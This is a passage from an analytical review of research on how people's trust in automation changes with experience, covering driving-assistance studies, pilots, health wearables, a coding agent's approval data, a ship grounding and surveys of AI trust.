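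The simulated operators' use of automation followed an S-shaped curve as their trust rose relative to their self-confidence. According to Gao and Lee's equation for the curve, an operator whose trust equals her self-confidence has about a 61% chance of using automatic control. The chance rises to about 88% when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and falls to about 25% when it is 0.3 lower. Earlier experiments had found curves of this general shape, but these numbers come from the simulation.

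The data barely tested the part of the model that explains how people get stuck in distrust. Every trial in See's experiment began in automatic mode, so participants regularly saw how the controller was doing, and Gao and Lee treated its capability as always visible. Changing how quickly beliefs return to their starting point when capability is not visible improved the fit by 5% at most.

There was some evidence of the loop in manual control, because participants could see how well they ran the plant by hand only by doing it. When Gao and Lee gave the simulated operators a very low opinion of their own manual ability, the fit fell to 29%. Giving them a very low opinion of the automation had little effect on the fit (75%), as one would expect when each trial begins by showing them how the automation works.

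Gao and Lee compared automation that people can always observe with automation that they can observe only while using it, but only in simulation. After a fault ended, simulated operators returned sooner to the automation they could always observe. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust in Lee and Moray's pump didn't recover fully, while people in some other experiments went back to repaired automation without delay. But those experiments also used different tasks and faults. A direct test would give two groups the same pump and faults. While running the pump by hand, only one group would see the speeds that the controller would have chosen.

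## Field studies of people using automation for weeks or months

Outside the laboratory, drivers, pilots and patients decide for themselves when to use automation, and nobody scores them afterwards. Researchers who follow them for weeks or months can see how trust develops in ordinary use, but they rarely know exactly how well the automation worked, so when trust rises, they often cannot tell whether it has moved closer to the automation's actual ability or gone past it.

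### Learning to use adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the car ahead. The driver still steers and has to take over in situations the sensors can't handle. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) followed 15 drivers who had never used ACC. After reading the owner's manual, each drove the same route ten times within two months.

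Trust rose steeply at first and levelled off at a fairly high value after the fifth drive, which corresponds to 185 km or three and a half hours at the wheel. It didn't decline afterwards. Beggiato and colleagues found that it followed the power law of learning, which in its simplest form is

T(*n*) = *a* × *n*ᵇ

Here T(*n*) is trust after drive *n*, *a* is trust after the first drive, and *b* determines how quickly trust grows. If *a* is 4 on a 7-point scale and *b* is 0.1, trust rises from 4.0 after the first drive to 4.3 after the second, 4.7 after the fifth and 5.0 after the tenth. The second drive adds about 0.3 points, while the tenth adds only 0.05. A power curve never becomes flat, so "levelled off" means further gains were too small to matter.

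Some of the early rise in trust may come from the questionnaire. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, the drivers rated their trust on the 12 statements by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, one of which concerns familiarity with the system.

Beggiato and colleagues also studied the drivers' mental models, their understanding of what the system does and where it fails. Limitations that the drivers had read about but never encountered on the road tended to disappear from these models. A driver who remembered on the first day that the system might not react to a certain kind of obstacle could have forgotten this by the tenth drive, when she trusted the system more. Her trust would then be worse calibrated for that kind of obstacle.

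#### What drivers had read beforehand

Matthias Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes a simulator study that separates trust from understanding more clearly. Three groups of 17 people drove 56 km of highway three times within six weeks, using the same adaptive cruise control. One group had read a correct description of the system, another had read a description that left out its problems, and the third had read about problems that never occurred.

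Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group. It also grew among drivers who had read about imaginary problems, though it started lower. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, trust fell throughout. But all three groups' mental models moved toward that of the correctly informed group, so the drivers who had read the idealised description trusted the system less as they understood it better. Their trust ratings alone would not have shown that their understanding had improved.

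The drivers also did a visual task on a screen while driving, and Beggiato used their pace to judge how alert they were to trouble ahead. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task in situations the system might not handle. Those given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced such a situation once, and on a real road that first experience could be a crash.

Drivers forget problems they don't encounter. This improves calibration if the problem is imaginary but worsens it if the problem is real but rare, and the driver has the same experience in either case. Beggiato and colleagues therefore recommend that cars remind drivers of the system's limitations from time to time.

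#### Longer use and actual failures

Several months of use don't necessarily correct a poor mental model. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* followed drivers of cars with assistance systems for six months. Drivers who began with little knowledge of the technology did not come to understand it better, and some understood it less well at the end than at the start.

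*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared drivers who already used the system with drivers who didn't. When the system failed, the drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted, but the study found no effect of trust. With 26 participants, it could have missed a moderate one. Still, the result suggests that a driver who knows where the system fails may respond well whether her general trust is high or low.

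A failure doesn't always reduce trust. Kazi's *Designer Driving* cites an experiment by Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) in which drivers trusted adaptive cruise control more after using it, and a malfunction did not change this when they had set a long distance to the car ahead. A long gap gives the driver more time to brake, so she may not regard the malfunction as serious. The same malfunction at a short gap could cause a collision, so her unchanged trust would be poorly calibrated if she later shortened the gap.

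### Trust that rises in one situation and falls in another

Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, asked about trust in particular driving situations instead of trust in general. Level 2 cars can steer and control their speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The participants were 106 employees of the Dutch national road authority, none of whom had been in a Level 2 car before. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and rode as a passenger. The cars were 2016 models from Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo.

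Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the car to handle 12 situations without them taking over. They did so before the drive, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the situations.

| Situation | Could the cars handle it? | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance in average traffic | Yes | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
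| Car ahead brakes hard | Yes | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Curve on the highway | Not always | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Heavy rain | Less reliably | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Driver's lane ends | No | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the road | No | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Speed limit drops | Only the Mercedes | 3.71 | 3.30 | 3.37 |

Trust rose in situations the cars could handle and mostly fell in those they couldn't. The average over all 12 situations barely moved, from 3.29 before the drive to 3.10 after it, so a single question about trust might have shown almost no effect of experience. But the resolution of trust improved. Before the drive, participants rated their trust in ordinary lane keeping 1.3 points higher than their trust in the cars to handle a lane that ends, which none of the cars could do. Afterwards the difference was 2.4 points.

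After the drive, trust still didn't match what the cars could do. None of the cars could detect a deer, so a well-informed driver would have rated their trust at 1, but the average was 2.20. Trust in the car to adjust to a lower speed limit stayed above the middle of the scale, although two of the three makes couldn't do it. Its fall from 3.71 to 3.30 wasn't statistically significant under the strict threshold that Walker and colleagues used because they tested 12 situations. Trust in the cars at night also fell. Walker and colleagues treat this as better calibration, but they don't report how well the cars drove in the dark.

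Participants trusted the car less to stop for a deer after driving it, although none of them had met one on the road. Walker and colleagues conclude that people can draw sound inferences about situations they haven't experienced. But the day began with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert sat beside every driver and explained what the car could do. Participants may have learned from the expert how the car would respond to a deer, rather than inferring it from their driving. The study had no group that heard the explanations without driving, or that drove without hearing them.

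Beggiato and colleagues found that limitations drivers don't encounter fade from their minds over ten drives, while Walker and colleagues found that trust in the cars' handling of situations drivers hadn't encountered had improved after one drive. These results are compatible, because Walker's Dutch drivers had just spoken to an expert and didn't use the car regularly in the two weeks before the follow-up. Only a study that let them keep driving could have shown whether their doubts about how the cars handle deer would last through a year of commuting without encountering any.

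*Trust in automated vehicles*, also with Francesco Walker as first author, argues that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations in which the driver has seen the system at work, rather than by hours or kilometres. Someone who has crossed the same wide curve a thousand times has learned about one situation. By this measure, ten drives on the same route give less experience than their distance suggests.

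#### Failures in the simulator

Researchers can't produce dangerous failures on demand on real roads, so they use simulators. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), people rode in a simulated car that was supposed to drive itself until it asked them to take over. In each of four drives of about five minutes, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two of the drives it displayed a warning when the gap became dangerous, and in the other two it didn't.

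Trust in automated driving fell significantly over the 90-minute session among the 50 people with valid data, particularly trust that such systems can handle complex situations. Whether the car gave a warning had the largest effect on their trust in it from drive to drive. The car failed in every test drive, so lower trust in that car was reasonable. But the questionnaire at the start and end asked about automated driving in general, and participants had learned little about any car except the simulated one.

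In other simulator experiments, a single malfunction in an otherwise reliable car lowered trust, but it recovered before the drive ended. People who had learned beforehand why malfunctions might happen showed no significant drop. Similarly, in Beggiato's study of adaptive cruise control, problems did lasting damage to trust only if drivers hadn't read about them.

Drivers can also come to trust a system more while seeing less safety benefit in it. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Gold and colleagues (2015) in which participants took a 20-minute simulator drive and the car prompted them to take over three times. Afterwards, participants saw less of a safety advantage in automated driving but trusted it more. They may have come to trust the car to warn them in time, which is a narrower and more accurate belief than thinking it drives better than they do.

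### Time away from the machine

People who rent a car or use an automated taxi may go weeks between rides. Hunter, Konishi and colleagues, in *The Interaction Gap*, tested what happens to trust during such gaps. Twenty-five people supervised a simulated self-driving car in two sessions of about 45 minutes, a week apart. The car stopped smoothly at some intersections and abruptly at others, and participants rated their trust after every drive.

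People whose trust rose during the first session tended to return a week later with less trust than they had left with, and those whose trust fell tended to return with more. Eighteen of the 25 people fitted this pattern, and the correlation between the change during the session and the change over the week was −0.57. Hunter and colleagues conclude that people "forget" some of the trust or distrust they gained and drift back toward where they started. Gao and Lee similarly assume in their model that beliefs return to their starting point when people can't see how the automation is doing.

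Much of this pattern could appear even if nobody's trust had changed. Each person's rating at the end of the first session is used to calculate both the change during the session and the change over the following week. If that rating is too high by chance, trust will seem to have risen and then fallen. Suppose that real trust stays constant and that the three ratings, at the start of the session, at its end and a week later, contain unrelated errors of the same typical size. The correlation between the two changes will then be −0.5 on average. The middle rating will be the highest or lowest of the three two times in three, so about 17 of 25 people will seem to drift back. The study's results are close to both figures.

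Averages over many people are less vulnerable to this problem, because random errors tend to cancel out. In Walker and colleagues' study, trust in lane keeping rose by 0.41 and then fell by 0.19 over two weeks, while trust during rain fell by 0.39 and then regained 0.14. But trust on curves fell by 0.82 and then by another 0.29. Hunter and colleagues also cite a study by Hartwich and colleagues (2019) in which trust did not differ significantly after eight weeks, although the automated car had made no mistakes. Some impressions may fade during a break, but the evidence doesn't show how quickly or which ones.

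### A month with partial automation

Researchers at IIHS, an insurer-funded US road-safety institute, and at MIT's AgeLab had people drive partly automated cars for a month and recorded their driving. They measured attention and use, which can change without any change in trust.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports on drivers of a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later study of three groups of Volvo drivers. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system,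 in both the first two weeks and the last two. Some drivers may therefore stop paying attention without first going through a period of growing trust.

The second study in that release followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Tesla's Autopilot reminds drivers to pay attention, escalates its warnings if they don't respond, and finally slows the car and locks them out of the system. According to the release, as Bob Wilson quotes it on an electric-car forum, the drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of the warnings.

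Green Car Reports quotes the finding that the drivers "quickly mastered the timing interval" of the reminders, learning how long they could wait before a reminder turned into something more serious. After thousands of warnings, they knew exactly what the safeguard would do and when. This is excellent calibration, but only to the safeguard, whose timing is no guide to whether the car will steer correctly through the next bend. Drivers get feedback on the warnings every few miles and on the limits of the steering perhaps once in months, so they learn the first much faster.

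Teslarati quotes the researchers' conclusion that some safeguards improved behaviour both immediately and in the longer term, while other changes pointed to unintended consequences. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, said that escalating reminders were very effective in getting drivers to change their behaviour. The study's 14 volunteers and one car model are too few to show how common either pattern is.

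#### Users with years of experience

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users who had used Autopilot for an average of about 27 months. Drivers reported that they had become complacent over time and had relaxed their eyes, hands and feet. Some let their minds wander, slept while driving, or hung weights on the steering wheel to trick the system that checks for the driver's hands.

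Most of these people also had Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished system that extended automated driving from highways to city streets. Tesla warned that it might "do the wrong thing at the worst time", and users found that it needed constant supervision and increased their stress and workload. They could therefore relax with one system and stay on guard with another in the same car, which is good functional specificity. This doesn't show that their trust in Autopilot was well calibrated, because drivers get far fewer reminders to watch a system that makes an obvious mistake every few thousand miles than one that makes a mistake on every trip, even though both need watching.

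The interviews have weaknesses as evidence of change. People described their earlier habits from memory, and Tesla had chosen many of them for the trial because they drove safely. The researchers recruited them from online communities of Tesla users, and 91 percent were men. Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish knowing violations, such as attaching a weight to the steering wheel, from misunderstandings, such as using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. A driver who weights the wheel may know that the car needs her attention and take the risk anyway, so better calibration wouldn't necessarily stop her.

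#### A car that changes overnight

Tesla owners also have to judge a system that software updates keep changing. *Trust and risky technologies* (Koskinen, Lyyra and colleagues, 2019) examines how Tesla Model S drivers' trust develops when their experience conflicts with what they expected the automation to do. *Dynamic Trust Formation in AI‐Enabled Automation*, a more recent case study, follows drivers' accounts in a Tesla forum over time. The drivers re-evaluated the system whenever they had new experiences or new information about it. Their trust became "compartmentalised", meaning they trusted it to different degrees for different purposes, and their ways of adapting diverged.

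Lee and See use the term "specificity" for compartmentalised trust, which suits a system that can steer well on a highway and badly at a junction. But an update can make a driver's distinctions out of date, for example if the car starts to brake for no reason under a bridge where it never did before. The forum posts can show how drivers reason about such changes, but not which drivers were right, because nobody measured how the car performed at each point. Drivers who post on forums may also notice more than other drivers.

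### A system that almost never acts

The US Air Force equipped its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System because fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or become so absorbed in a target that they fly into the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map, and takes over at the last moment to roll the wings level and pull up. Its designers gave avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way priority over preventing collisions, so most pilots will rarely or never experience it taking over.

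In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) during the first year of a field study. They asked how the pilots had formed their opinions of the system, how well they understood it and what stories they had heard about it. Pilots generally accepted and trusted the system.

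Pilots could learn from their own flying whether the system interrupted them for no reason. They could learn much less about whether it would save them, because a pilot who never comes close to the ground by mistake never tests it. They had to rely on flight tests, explanations and accounts from pilots it had rescued, so Lee and See's bases of process and purpose matter more here than a personal record of performance. Such trust can be well calibrated if the accounts are representative. Rescued pilots can tell colleagues what happened, but a pilot whom the system failed to save may have died, in which case the account has to come from accident investigators.

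### Health wearables and the evidence of the body

Smartwatch wearers see the device's output all day but seldom learn whether it is right. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearing Trust*, interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. Before using a device, they judged it by its price, brand and medical appearance. One participant chose a device priced at over 300 instead of a similar one at over 70, because something that cheap was "more like a toy".

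As people used the devices, they began to base their trust on other signs. They trusted devices that displayed curves and updated quickly, even when they couldn't explain the curves. One participant noticed that the numbers changed after only a few steps and concluded that the device was monitoring constantly. People trusted a device less if it loaded slowly, lost its connection or had a tight strap. None of these signs shows how accurate the sensor is, although a lost connection can mean missing data.

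Over longer periods, participants compared the readings with how they felt. One believed a report of bad sleep only when tired the next day. Another found heart-rate readings accurate when running but strange when sitting, and so trusted them more when running. Meng and colleagues call this conditional trust and point out that it developed without an accurate understanding of how the devices work or when they fail.

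This trust has high specificity, and it may be fairly accurate for heart rate during exercise. But people can check a device against their own bodies only for conditions they can feel. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a person who feels well may reject a correct warning and think the device exaggerates. The check then fails when a monitor would be most useful. Participants in the laboratory experiments without feedback had the same problem, because they could judge an aid only by how often it agreed with them.

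The researchers didn't test any devices, so they can't say whose trust was too high. They also interviewed each person only once, asking them to recall how their views had changed. They document how people decide without an independent measure of accuracy, which the participants still lacked after four months of daily use.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Software companies can record reliance for far more people than researchers could interview. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published an analysis of such records, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. Part of it concerns Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code for a user. By default, Claude Code asks permission before it takes certain actions, but users can let it approve its actions automatically.

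Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full automatic approval. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the program does in response to one instruction.

The approvals alone might suggest that trust had grown, and the interruptions alone that it had shrunk. Anthropic interprets the two figures as a change in how experienced users supervise. They stop checking each action in advance, let the program work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures are also linked because a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and so has less need to interrupt, while a user who has switched on automatic approval can object only by interrupting.

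These figures measure reliance, and Anthropic didn't ask users about their trust. Someone may switch on automatic approval because the requests are tedious, even if her opinion of the program hasn't changed. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, so we can't use them to judge calibration. Anthropic sells the product it analyzed, and the people who reach 750 sessions are those who chose to keep using it. The program also improved during the period, so some of the added reliance may have been justified.

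### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty entered service in 1992 with an integrated navigation system, in which an autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. The system had worked well for its officers for about three years when the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. The ship ran aground on that voyage, and the US National Transportation Safety Board reported its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

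Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading alone. This method, called dead reckoning, doesn't correct for the sideways push of wind and current. The receiver's display showed the change only in small letters. The autopilot was not designed to recognise the change and kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

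The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island on the night of 10 June, about 34 hours into the voyage and about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. By then the fault had gone unnoticed for well over the 24 hours that Lee and See report.

The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so no single reading looked wrong. The officers checked the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the same GPS receiver that guided the autopilot, so the two agreed even when both were wrong. The ship also carried a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which would have exposed the error if the officers had compared it with the GPS.

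The officers had other evidence about the ship's position on the last evening. The officer on watch expected to pass a buoy marking the approach to Boston, and when the radar showed a buoy at about the right time, he took it for that one. It was a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Later the next buoy failed to appear, and lookouts reported lights and discoloured water that didn't fit the ship's supposed position, but the officers kept to their course.

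The Safety Board named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as a probable cause, along with the company's failure to train them properly to use it and shortcomings in the system's design. People in laboratory studies have also missed failures of machines that had been working reliably, but those failures came within an hour or so. The Royal Majesty's officers had seen three years of accurate positions, which gave them good reason to trust the GPS when its antenna was connected but little knowledge of how the system would behave without that connection.

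## Surveys and pooled studies of familiarity

Laboratory and field studies follow small groups of people as they get to know one machine. Surveys reach thousands of people and compare those who know a technology well with those who don't. If those who know it well trust it more, familiarity may have built the trust, but the two groups may also have differed from the start.

### Support for AI among people who use it

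In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) analysed two surveys of 1,000 US adults each, from 2018 and 2020. Respondents rated their support for AI in self-driving cars, surgery, the defence of computer networks, and weapons on a scale from 1 to 4. The 2020 survey also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, with points for using AI at home and at work, for recognising that an algorithm picks the films a streaming service suggests, and for answering two questions about AI correctly.

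People with higher familiarity scores were more supportive of AI in cars, surgery and network defence, but not in weapons. In the analysis of self-driving cars, each extra point of familiarity went with about 0.09 more support on the four-point scale, so two people at opposite ends of the familiarity index would differ by a little under half a point. Of the 1,000 people, 648 scored 0 or 1 on the index and only three scored 5.

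Within the index, using AI was associated with more support, but answering the knowledge questions correctly was not. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the questions were too hard. Another possibility is that people who like new technology both use and support it, whether or not they understand it.

The same doubt applies to their finding on ridesharing. Support for self-driving cars was 42% among people who had never used a ridesharing app and 63% among those who had used one a few times a year. Horowitz and colleagues argue that someone who already lets a stranger drive finds it easier to hand the driving to a machine. But support did not keep rising with use. It was 67% among people who rode a few times a month and 64% among those who rode a few times a week. If being driven by others built support gradually, the frequent riders should have shown clearly more of it. The jump between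 "never" and "a few times a year" looks more like a difference between kinds of people. Willingness to ride in a self-driving car did keep rising with use, from 50% to 85%, but only 13 people were in the most frequent group.

The paper is subtitled *How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, but its evidence for contempt is weak. Horowitz and colleagues expected drivers to resist handing control to the car. The 123 people without a driver's licence were more supportive of self-driving cars than the licence holders (2.52 against 2.37), but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's other evidence is that people supported self-driving cars in general more than they were willing to ride in one (2.41 against 2.19 in 2020). That gap shows caution about personal risk, but not that familiarity causes it. People with higher familiarity scores were more willing to use the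 technology themselves.

Support also differs from trust. Someone may support AI surgery because it could shorten waiting lists and still not want it for themselves. Willingness to ride in a self-driving car comes closer to trust as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it.

### Reliance that rises and then falls

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured what people did with AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide from the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more planes. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had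 finished its testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate their knowledge. The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after advice from the AI.

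| Measure of background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Correct answers to two questions about AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Programming, and use of AI applications | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall appears in every row, but the fall is less certain than the rise. For the combined index *x*, which runs from 0 to 1, the estimates come from a curve in which

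change in log-odds of switching = 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This curve peaks at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people more background meant more switching. The curve reaches 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody had. At the highest score in the sample, about 0.9, it gives roughly 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The uncorrected averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, so the turning point is uncertain. The evidence for the right-hand end of the knowledge row is weaker still, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions correctly.

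Switching is also a poor measure of overreliance. The AI was right about half of the time, so a change of answer could as easily correct a mistake as create one. Horowitz and Kahn separately examined whether changes were improvements among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Of their changes between right and wrong answers, about half were improvements among those with little background in AI, and nearly 70% among those with the most. This is better evidence that familiarity goes with good judgement about when to rely on AI. But the researchers did not assign people's background in AI, so people who know about AI may simply be better at this kind of puzzle.

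#### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets had much more background in AI (0.41 against 0.25 on the index), but their general trust in AI was almost the same (0.61 against 0.59).

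In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that a wrong recommendation would mislead a cadet 8% of the time and a member of the public 18% of the time. But background in AI predicted nothing once the analysis included which group a person belonged to. Something else must explain the difference, which could be the cadets' military training, the kind of student West Point admits, or the three years between the survey of the public in 2022 and that of the cadets in 2025.

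Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of cases, but these figures seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, about 524 rounds would have included advice, and the study analysed 516. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected the advice, so the 44% is a poor measure of distrust.

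Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when told its testing was unfinished, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration. The cadets used the description sensibly, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, and they had no way to find that out.

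### Tesla drivers, and the drivers who gave up

Surveys of people who use a particular machine find a stronger link between familiarity and trust. Dikmen's *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) reports a survey of Tesla owners designed with Catherine Burns. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 109 drivers who used Autopilot rated their current trust at 4.02 on average and recalled their initial trust as 2.83. Drivers who used Autopilot more frequently also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.52). Trust in Summon, which parks the car and fetches it without anyone at the wheel, rose less, from a recalled 3.11 to 3.80.

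Dikmen acknowledges that almost everyone in the survey was still using these systems and that people who had stopped after a serious failure might feel differently. Suppose that 100 people start using a system, and 50 rate their trust at 9 out of 10 while the other 50 rate it at 5, for an average of 7. If 40 of the people who gave a 5 then quit, the average among the remaining users rises to about 8.3, even if no one changes their rating.

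| | People at 9 | People at 5 | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 7.0 |
| After 40 people quit | 50 | 10 | 8.3 |

A researcher comparing new and experienced users would find that the experienced users trusted the system 1.3 points more, even though no user's trust had changed.

Asking drivers to recall their initial trust, as Dikmen did, avoids this error because it compares people with themselves, but a similar error remains. Suppose everyone starts at 5, half the users have good experiences and rise to 7, and the other half have bad ones, fall to 3 and quit. The average change is zero, but a survey of the remaining users would show trust rising by two points. To avoid this error, a study would have to keep surveying the people who quit, which few studies of long-term users do.

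The people who stopped using the system may have had good reason to, if faint road markings where they lived made it work badly. Those who kept using it may also have been right to trust it on their own roads, but their high rating would still be a bad guide for a new owner who lives where the markings are faint.

#### Trust as the cause of familiarity

Familiarity may also result from trust, since a driver who trusts Autopilot switches it on more often and so becomes more familiar with it. Dikmen accepts both directions, and there is a hint of this one in the data. Initial trust could not have come from later driving, and drivers who remembered trusting Autopilot more at first also used it more often at the time of the survey (a correlation of 0.30).

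That argument depends on the drivers' memories being accurate, and another result gives a reason to doubt them. The 68 Autopilot users who had experienced some kind of failure trusted the system less than the others did, but they also remembered trusting it less at the beginning. A failure can't reduce the trust someone had before it happened. Perhaps it changed how these drivers remembered their initial trust, or perhaps wary drivers are quicker to notice failures and more inclined to test the system's limits. Dikmen thinks the wariness came first.

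A third problem, which can occur together with the other two, is that something else may cause both familiarity and trust. A person who enjoys gadgets will buy the car early, use its features often and forgive its mistakes. Researchers can adjust for age, income and education, but not for anything they have not measured. To find out how experience affects trust, they have to give it to some people and not to others, or follow the same people from their first use.

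### Rising use and falling trust

Horowitz and colleagues found no growth in trust in AI between their two surveys, in 2018 and 2020. Average support for AI fell slightly for surgery (from 2.48 to 2.37), weapons (2.20 to 2.03) and network defence (2.57 to 2.36), and the small rise for cars could have been chance. If using a technology made people trust it, trust in AI should have grown as more people used it.

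*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, taken after chatbots had become common. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% of people use AI regularly and 46% are willing to trust it, so at least 20% use it regularly without being willing to trust it. Some may have no good alternative, like the pump operators who turned to an unreliable controller when they couldn't cope by hand, and others may check what it gives them. But 66% also reported relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, so for many users low trust does not lead to careful checking.

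These figures describe a single moment. The best-known source for a trend is the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more than 49,000 developers took part in 2025. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

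| Share of developers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| distrust its accuracy | 31% | 46% |

In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive gave rounder numbers for the same fall in trust, from about 40% to about 30%.

Newcomers alone can't explain the fall in trust from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. If the survey asked about trust only among developers who used AI or planned to, that was 76 of every 100 developers in 2024, and 43% of them, or about 33, trusted the output. If all eight newcomers in 2025 distrusted it and nobody else changed their mind, 33 of 84 would still trust it, or 39%. Either developers who already used AI lost some trust, or different kinds of developers answered in the two years. The second explanation is a real possibility, because Stack Overflow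 recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged visitors are the most likely to see the survey (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). A programmer who now asks a chatbot instead of the website may never see it.

If the fall in trust is real, experience could have caused it. The Decoder reports that most developers spend more time than they expected fixing AI-generated code, which is often almost right. They could learn this only by using the tools. Developers may have trusted the tools too much at first and corrected for it, or they may have overreacted to visible mistakes while the tools were improving. The survey can't show which, because it records developers' opinions of the code, not how often the code is correct.

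### Different kinds of familiarity

These surveys use words such as "familiar" and "experience" to mean different things. In Horowitz and Kahn's index, familiarity means having heard about AI from friends, family or the news, and their experience measure covers programming and the use of AI applications. The Tesla survey's measure is months of driving one car. Stack Overflow's figures show the spread of AI through a profession, and a developer who tried a tool once in 2023 counts as much in the total as someone who uses it every hour.

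These kinds of familiarity could have opposite effects. Reading about AI in the news may make people expect a lot from it, while using it may teach them where it fails. Even a measure of one kind can be misleading. Tesla owners who gave their knowledge of Autopilot a higher rating trusted it slightly more, but nobody tested what they knew, and people who trust a system may just feel that they understand it.

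Familiarity with the task is different from familiarity with the machine. Dikmen cites an experiment by Sanchez and colleagues (2014) in which farmers relied less on an automated aid than people who knew nothing about farming. The farmers could judge for themselves, so they needed the aid less. In Lee and Moray's terms, knowing the task raises self-confidence, and knowing the machine changes trust. An experienced driver who has just bought her first Tesla is familiar with driving but not with the machine, and a survey question about "experience" could measure either kind of familiarity.

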